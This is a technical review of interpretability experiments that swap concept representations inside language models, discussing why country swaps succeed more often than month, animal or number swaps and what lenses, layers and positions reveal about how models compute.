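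They then exchanged the contents of the subspace between every pair of test prompts and recorded whether the exchange worked in both directions. It did for about 10% of pairs. Most of these pairs fell into two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Within each group, exchanges worked about 98% of the time, but exchanges between cities with different languages mostly failed.

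The 98% is weak evidence that the subspace can change the language a model gives for a city. Swapping two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so an edit that does nothing would pass. Li and colleagues also searched specifically for groups in which at least 98% of pairs worked.

The overall figure of 10% may have the same cause. If, for example, 25% of the cities were English-speaking and 20% Spanish-speaking, pairs within those two groups would make up about 10% of all pairs.

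Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS partly isolated language only by discarding most of the information that distinguishes languages. This is consistent with the earlier difficulty in separating country from language. It does not suggest that replacing a whole city would fail, because that edit would change the country and language together.

### What happens when researchers replace the whole country

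An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B swapped the activations for the United Kingdom and India. Each prompt gave two example cities with their currency codes, then one of six British or six Indian cities. To answer, the model had to use the city's country, which the prompt did not name.

The experimenter picked out four features for India and three for the United Kingdom. A feature is a learned direction that responds to a recognizable kind of input. These features were at the last position of the prompt, in layers 18 to 23 of 26. Each country's features were active only for that country's cities.

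For the British cities, the experimenter multiplied the British features by −2 and added the Indian features at twice the strength they had for Mumbai. This changed the model's top answer from GBP to INR. The reverse exchange changed the answer for Indian cities from INR to GBP.

Setting the original country's features to zero gave less clean results than making them negative. The rest of the activation may still have contained information about the original country, which the negative values canceled out. Leftover facts about the country could explain this, but so could British features that the experimenter missed. The experiment tested only currency, so it does not show whether the country's capital or language would have changed too.

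A different kind of evidence concerns how capitals relate to countries. If the representation of "Athens" consists of a part for Greece and a part for being a capital, then subtracting Greece and adding China should give "Beijing". Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this on Llama 2 7B:

1. They ran the model on each place name after the words "She travelled to" and recorded the activation at the name's last token.
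2. They transformed each activation with the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words, as opposed to their spelling.
3. They calculated Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest of all the words in the task.

After the transformation, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% without it. For capitals, this method was about as accurate as giving the model five examples and asking it directly. Across the tested tasks, the transformation worked equally well when reduced to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions.

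The result suggests that capitals and countries overlap in a regular way. If the same is true of the capital that the model retrieves at the word "Greece", a country swap could change the capital even after retrieval. This corresponds to a high ρ in the earlier example. But the evidence is indirect, because the arithmetic used separate activations for "Athens" and "Greece". The experiment also measured only distances between vectors, not whether an edit would change the model's answer.

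On their project page, Feucht, Wallace and Bau connect their result to earlier work on GPT-2 Medium. In that model, later layers produced a vector that changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" when added to the representation of "Poland". They speculate that this may be the same vector as Athens − Greece. If so, the model computes the capital from the country fairly late, and a swap in the middle layers would happen early enough to affect the capital.

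### Countries have many facts and still swap best

Of the 48 country swaps, 42 succeeded, which suggests that the number of leftover facts doesn't determine how hard a swap is. If it did, countries should be among the hardest categories, because a model probably retrieves more facts about France than about March or the number seven. Months and numbers also have many associations. March has 31 days, is the third month and brings spring to the northern hemisphere. Seven is odd, prime and the number of days in a week.

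The explanation could still hold if the kind of fact matters more than the number of facts. Only France has Paris as its capital, while dogs, horses and many other animals have four legs. A model might store unique facts close to an entity's identity and widely shared facts separately. A country swap would then change the capital, but an animal swap would not change the number of legs.

If this version is right, a country swap should change the model's answer about the capital more readily than its answer about the continent, since dozens of countries share a continent. Country and language are hard to separate in RAVEL, which fits the idea that specific facts lie close to a country's identity. But the four-category experiment included a question about continents, and only six country swaps failed across all four questions, so a large difference between capitals and continents is unlikely.

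Comparing members of the same category would be a better test of whether the number of facts matters. A model has probably learned fewer facts about Bhutan than about France, so Bhutan should be easier to replace if leftover facts are the main obstacle. In the Gemma experiment's initial tests, however, swaps with countries that appear less often in text did not work, possibly because the model lacked clear features for them.

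RAVEL cannot settle this question because researchers chose its attributes, so their number does not show how many facts a model retrieves. The dataset lists six attributes for cities, five for Nobel laureates and four for each of its other entity types.

### Whether the facts arrive before the swap

The explanation could also still hold if the model retrieves facts about different kinds of entities at different layers. Countries would swap best if the model retrieved facts about animals and numbers before the layers that the swap edits, but used a country's identity to find its facts later.

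The available evidence does not show such a difference. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict attributes from activations at layer 7 of 32 in Llama 2. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on cities and physical objects that were not in their training data.

| Entity | Attribute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| City | Continent | 96% |
| City | Country | 78% |
| City | Language | 60% |
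| Physical object | Biological category | 90% |
| Physical object | Size | 86% |
| Physical object | Color | 49% |

Only 22% of the way through the model, facts about places were thus about as easy to read as facts about objects, a group that includes animals. If Claude retrieves facts at a similar depth, it had already retrieved France's continent when the swap took effect, yet country swaps still worked.

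The accuracies are only a rough guide, because picking the right continent out of six is easier than picking the right country out of 158. A classifier can also detect information that the model does not use to answer.

The attributes also become easier to separate in later layers. For a city's country, MDAS found a subspace with a fairly high Cause score from layer 8, but the Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. So the best layer for changing one fact may come after the best layer for replacing the whole entity. RAVEL has no months or number words, so its results don't show whether their facts separate earlier or later.

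Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence on timing in Claude. On two-hop questions, they compared swapping the unstated intermediate, such as spider for ant, with swapping the answer directly, such as 8 for 6. At the median, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model. The model therefore used the intermediate before computing the answer, which leaves time for a swap to work. However, they did not break the comparison down by category, and their questions never named the intermediate, so the model had no name token at which to store its facts.

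The Gemma experiment fits the timing explanation for countries, since the country features still controlled the currency in layers 18 to 23 of 26. There is no matching evidence that models retrieve facts about animals and numbers early enough to prevent a swap.

When Engels and colleagues edit weekdays, they also average out the rest of the activation, which suggests a direct test for animals. At an animal's name, a researcher could swap the two animals' directions and replace everything else with the average over many animals. This would remove most of the source's leftover facts without adding any specific to the target. If the model then gave the right number of legs for the new animal much more often, leftover facts would be a likely cause of the original failures. If it still failed, the two directions probably do not contain enough information for the later layers to look up the new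 animal's facts.

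## Whether the model computes through the representation that was swapped

A swap changes the answer only if later layers compute the answer from the part of the activation that the swap edits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives roughly this explanation for why swaps work better in some categories than in others.

Their explanation rests on workspace loading, the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the source's J-lens vector, averaged over the position of the source word and the position where the model gives its answer. Swaps mostly failed where loading was low. Countries, which nearly always swapped, had the highest loading, and number words, which never swapped at normal strength, had the lowest.

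### What low loading could mean

Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the number-word result. The model may compute with small integers outside the "workspace", their name for the J-lens content that many parts of the network read. An edit along J-lens vectors would then leave the computation unchanged. Or the model may have a working representation of seven that does not align with the J-lens vector for the word "seven", so the edit does not change that representation. The number helix makes the second explanation plausible, because a number's position on several circles need not resemble the direction that makes a model output "seven".

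The correlation between loading and success doesn't show which of these readings is correct, and it is weak evidence that loading matters at all. With only four categories, the same category would rank highest on both measures and the same one lowest on both by chance one time in 12.

Low loading also makes the edit smaller. Suppose a country prompt has coordinates of 3 for the source and 1 for the target, a number prompt has 0.3 and 0.1, and the vectors are at right angles. The swap shifts the difference between the source and target coordinates by 4 for the country and 0.4 for the number. If the answer changes only after a shift of 1, the number swap fails even at double strength, although later layers use both categories in the same way. Making the edit the same length in every category would remove this problem. Comparing members within a category would also help, since the questions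 would then be the same.

The antonyms in Gemma are a clear precedent for the second reading, because copying the whole activation usually worked where the two-direction swap failed. Zahedi and colleagues found across 100 pairs that the worse the J-lens ranked the original word at its own position, the less the swap's change resembled the change from copying the activation (a rank correlation of −0.62).

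One antonym swap did work at strength 4, but only at layers 18 to 20, where replacing "undue" with "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban". Before layer 18, the J-lens showed only formatting tokens at both words. From layer 21, information about the word had already reached later positions, so changing it had no effect. For "comfortable", the lens first ranked the word in its top five at layer 23, too late for a swap to work. A low average loading could hide a similar timing mismatch for number words.

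### Concepts that are present but unused

High loading does not guarantee that a swap will work either. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they gave the model four kinds of task and swapped the J-lens coordinates of Spanish and French across the question.

| Task | Result of the Spanish-to-French swap |
|---|---|
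| Name the language | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Infer something from the language | A famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and the old currency from the peseta to the franc |
| Continue the passage | The model went on in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | The model still noticed an inserted French sentence |

Across eight passages, the first two kinds of answer followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the other two hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so the swap's effect depended on the task rather than on how visible the concept was. A model apparently does not need to use a general representation of "Spanish" to continue a Spanish text.

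*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated this and many of the other experiments on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and found the same contrast between explicit and automatic uses of language. The overall success rate in the four-category experiment was 42% of 192 trials, compared with 40% in the original.

In the character-count experiment, a swap changed both the stated length of a line and the first letter of that number, which shows that numbers can pass from one group to the other. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to continue the same passages, which had line breaks at a regular width. The model must track the length of a line to break it in the right place, but in this task number tokens were absent from the J-lens, and the swap did not move the line breaks.

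Number tokens appeared at 20 positions in the example passage when the question asked for the count, and at even more when it asked for the first letter. The first-letter question is better evidence that the model computes through the swapped number, because its answer is a letter. An edit that merely pushed the model to say a different number would not explain why the letter changed.

Whether this kind of swap works on a number therefore depends partly on what the model has to do with the number. Swaps of number words may have scored zero in the four-category experiment because the model could answer the questions without putting the number in this form.

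### Numbers inside a calculation

In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swaps worked on the intermediate results 21 and 42 but not on the operands 4 and 17. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model performs the first addition outside the workspace and puts only the result in it. The number words in the four-category experiment are like the operands because they also appear in the prompt and the model can start processing them immediately.

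The 2 never appeared as a separate concept in the analysis of the calculation, but "doubled" did. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" made 70 (21 × 3 + 7) the most likely answer. The model had apparently combined the number with the multiplication sign, so the J-lens vector for "2" would have been the wrong one to edit. The second reading of the number-word result describes this kind of mismatch. Swapping the final 7 made the expected new answer much more likely, but not the most likely.

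The depth of the edit also matters. In another Claude model, Opus 4.5, the researchers changed these values one layer at a time, using differences between average activations instead of J-lens vectors. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71% of the way through the model, and changing 42 only at around 79%. An edit to a number that the model uses would therefore look like an edit to an unused number if it were made at the wrong depth.

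### Where the model reads the concept

A concept can be readable at two positions while the model uses it at only one. Zahedi and colleagues showed this with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using the J-lens, they found "Texas" at the word "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last token of the prompt. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento", but the same replacement at the last token made the model say "California".

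Across all questions about US cities, a swap at the last token produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs, compared with 92% for a swap at the city. For cities elsewhere, the figures were 22% and 98%. At the last token, the state's direction seems to represent mainly a word that the model might say next. By the time it appears there, the model has few layers left to look up a capital.

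Swapping the state or country at the city's position also worked better than swapping the city itself, which succeeded for 65% of pairs in the US and 85% elsewhere. This suggests that later layers rely more on the state or country than on the city's name.

Gurnee and colleagues edit every token, so they don't have to choose a position, but they still have to choose the layers. The right layers vary from model to model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places the start of the second step at layer 6 in a small model trained on two-step questions, because the final answer begins to gain probability there. In that model, a swap of the intermediate concept would have to take effect before layer 6.

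### Splitting a representation into two parts

The experiments so far edit J-lens vectors directly. To find out how much of a concept's effect these vectors account for, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each concept and split it into the best approximation they could build from a small number of J-lens vectors and the remainder.

They first used the task in which the model thinks of a member of a category and then names it. They calculated the full representation of a concept by taking the average activation just before the model answers a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-lens part, built from 16 vectors, accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately, with the edits scaled to the same size.

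The test on two-hop questions used 90 prompts, more than before. Each intermediate's representation was the average activation over prompts that hinted at it in different ways, minus the average over all intermediates. The J-lens part now used 25 vectors and accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-hop question: target's answer first |
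|---|---|---|
| The words' own J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the full representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remaining part | 5% | 28% |
| The remaining part, with the J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run, so that later layers could not rebuild the new concept in that form. Most of the 28% then disappeared, so the remaining part had worked mainly by changing the J-lens part in later layers.

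The two-hop column is more informative. A J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word, so its success in a naming task follows partly from that definition. In a two-hop question, the model has to use the concept to find a different word.

These results also limit how much the arrangement of a category's members can explain, because a small share of the variance had most of the effect. Later layers may use a part of the representation that accounts for little of the variation among months or countries, and a subspace that captures most of that variation may miss it.

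The same method could help decide between the two readings for number words. A researcher would build a full representation of each number from varied prompts and use the same swap for all four number questions. If all four answers changed, the model would have a shared representation that the J-lens vectors miss. If the swap worked for only some questions, separate circuits would be more likely.

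### Through the intermediate or straight to the answer

A successful two-hop swap does not prove that the model looked up a fact about the new intermediate, because the directions for a country and its capital may overlap. Swapping the countries would then also swap the capitals.

In the simplest version of this idea, the vector for France is the sum of a French direction f and a country direction n, and the vector for Paris is the sum of f and a capital direction k. Similarly, the vector for China is the sum of a Chinese direction c and n, and the vector for Beijing is the sum of c and k.

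- Replacing France with China moves the activation along (c + n) − (f + n) = c − f.
- Replacing Paris with Beijing moves it along (c + k) − (f + k) = c − f.

The two swaps push in exactly the same direction. If the model separately works out that the question asks for a capital, either swap can produce "Beijing" without the model looking up the capital of China.

The outside researcher Anthropic commissioned to review the study raised this possibility. In a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate on some prompts, as one would expect from the overlap. The reviewer still thought this explanation unlikely overall, because on Claude the intermediate swap took effect earlier in the model than the answer swap. If both swaps worked through a shared direction, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

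The timing is good evidence for the two-hop questions as a group. However, Gurnee and colleagues measured it on successful trials from one model and pooled the questions, so swaps on a minority of questions could still succeed because of the overlap. This is most likely for questions about capitals, since subtracting Greece's vector from Athens's and adding China's gives a vector close to Beijing's.

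*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) gives independent reasons to expect that models only sometimes compute through an intermediate result. The paper studies tasks in which a model must apply one function to an input x and a second function to the result, written g(f(x)). Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect the intermediate f(x) in the residual stream in some cases, but in others the model reached the answer with no detectable trace of it.

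The model's route was strongly related to the geometry of its word embeddings. The direct route dominated where adding the same vector to each input's embedding led to the final answer. For example, if the same vector led from Dallas to Austin and from Oakland to Sacramento, a model could add that vector without ever representing Texas. There would then be no representation of Texas to swap for one of California.

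Geometry may therefore influence swaps through how regularly a category's members relate to the answers, which has little to do with whether the category is ordered. Swaps could then work better for countries than for animals. If a country's vector overlaps with those of its capital and language, a swap could change the answer whether or not the model performs a lookup. There is no obvious common step from "spider" to "8" and from "ant" to "6", so an animal swap would depend on the lookup. Nobody has tested this explanation on the four categories.

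The results for Gemma show why a lens reading alone cannot identify the model's route from city to capital. For US cities, the state appeared at an earlier layer than its capital at the last token in 92% of the questions that the model answered correctly, as expected if the model finds the state first and then the capital. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of questions, which Zahedi and colleagues compare to a memorized link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's position succeeded 98% of the time in this second group. Either the model did use the country, or the swap changed the capital directly.

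### When the original word is still in the prompt

In the four-category experiment, the prompt names the source, whereas in a two-hop question the model has to infer it. When the source is named, the model can still use the unedited word, or facts it retrieved from that word in early layers.

This may explain why removing a concept often does less than replacing it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version of the experiment, performance on two-hop questions fell to near zero, but performance on tasks that need only simple recall or classification barely fell. Completing a prompt such as "The capital of France is" also takes only simple recall. Successful country swaps show that the model will use a new country if the edit supplies one, but not that it needs this representation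 to answer the original question.

Wang and Reid observed a model returning to its original answer after a swap. They ran the four-category experiment on Ouro-2.6B, an unusual model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. The swap succeeded in 38% of trials when they applied it in the second, third and fourth passes, and in 21% when they applied it only in the second. In the trials that failed, the target's answer had typically risen to seventh place by the end of the second pass but fell back to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first. The later passes had evidently recomputed the original concept from the prompt.

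Editing only the fourth pass succeeded in 25% of trials. The others failed because the original answer was already in first place, and the swap typically raised the target's answer only to 11th. An edit can therefore fail because it comes so early that the model undoes it, or so late that the answer is already determined.

The effect of timing differed between categories. The table shows successes out of 48. The months figure in the last row is the total minus countries and animals, so it also includes any successes for number words.

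| Passes edited | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second only | about 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Fourth only | about 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Second to fourth | about 30 | at most about 19 | 24 |

Countries again swapped best, and they did about as well whichever passes were edited. Months swapped better than animals when the edit came late, but worse when it came early or covered all three passes. On Claude, months had ranked above animals, which was the only direct support for the idea that ordered categories swap more easily. That ranking does not hold across models, or even across edits to the same model.

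Overlap between the words' directions does not explain the pattern well either. The average cosine similarity between J-lens directions was 0.36 for countries, 0.39 for animals and 0.67 for months. Countries and animals have almost the same average, yet the results of animal swaps depended much more on which passes the researchers edited.

This kind of recovery is easier to see in Ouro than in an ordinary model, and perhaps more common, because Ouro runs its layers repeatedly. An ordinary model runs each layer once, but its later layers can still use information from earlier positions, so a swap that covers too few layers or positions could fail in a similar way.

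### Names of several tokens

Gurnee and colleagues think some of their swaps failed because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. The model's working representation of a concept may not match the vector for any single token, even when the concept has a one-token name.

Their proposed remedy, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote short passages that each stopped just before one of the words would naturally appear. For each word w, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of its passages to get μ_w, and calculated

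t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ is the average over all the words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The subtraction removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse matrix then reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

A swap with these vectors works as before. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". After a swap from Tchaikovsky to Beethoven, it answered "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first fragments did not have this effect. In a test with 53 pairs of one-token concepts and 59 pairs of longer ones, J-lens swaps became much less successful as names grew longer, but template-lens swaps did not.

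Because the template lens learns from passages that lead up to a word, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept. A successful swap with one of its vectors would therefore be weaker evidence that the model computes through that concept.

Gong, Huang and Wang (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026) derive vectors for names longer than one token with a method called Concept Lens. They ask the model to remember a concept, then give it an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. To get the vector, they take the activations during that sentence and subtract the typical activation at each position. To check the method, they split one-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived vectors from the fragments. In at least 98% of cases, the nearest of 500 J-lens vectors was the one for the original word.

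They then tested swaps on pairs of prompts that ask the same kind of question about different unstated concepts. Five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters each completed 2,400 trials. A full swap removed the source's component from the activation and added the target's. They also tested the removal and the addition separately. The table gives averages over the five models for the J-lens version, along with two comparisons. A swap is clean if the target's answer is among the ten most likely tokens and the original answer is not.

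| Edit | Target's answer in top ten | Original answer still in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | 46% | 16% | 40% |
| Add the target only | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Remove the source only | 5% | 36% | 1% |
| Full swap with the template lens | 16% | 65% | 5% |
| Add a random direction | 3% | 94% | 1% |

The new answer came mostly from adding the target. Removing the source pushed the original answer out of the top ten in about two-thirds of trials but put almost nothing specific in its place. The full swap did better than either half alone in every model, although the rate of clean swaps ranged from 16% in Qwen3.6-27B to 59% in Llama-3.3-70B.

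Gong and colleagues measure how much of the target the other prompt's activation contains and use that to set how much to add. Their rule would be useful for retesting number words because, unlike a coordinate swap, it would add the target at its natural strength even where the source is weak.

The template lens's poor result conflicts with Gurnee and colleagues, who report success with it. The two studies used different models, questions and measures of success. The open models usually still gave the original answer after the template-lens swap, so the edit may have been too weak in those models.

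Gong and colleagues and Wang and Reid each tried removing concepts from Qwen3.6-27B, and their differing results fit the idea that the model can recover a concept from the prompt if the prompt names it. When the concept was unstated, removing it left the original answer in the top ten in only 43% of trials. When the prompt named the concept, removing its J-lens direction left the model's answer correct in 72%, even though staying correct is a stricter test than staying in the top ten. The comparison is rough because the edits also differ in other ways. A direct test would repeat the four-category experiment with prompts that only imply the source, such as "the month of Valentine's Day" instead of "February". If months, animals and number words then swapped about as well as countries, the original gaps would have come largely from the model recovering the source from the prompt's words.
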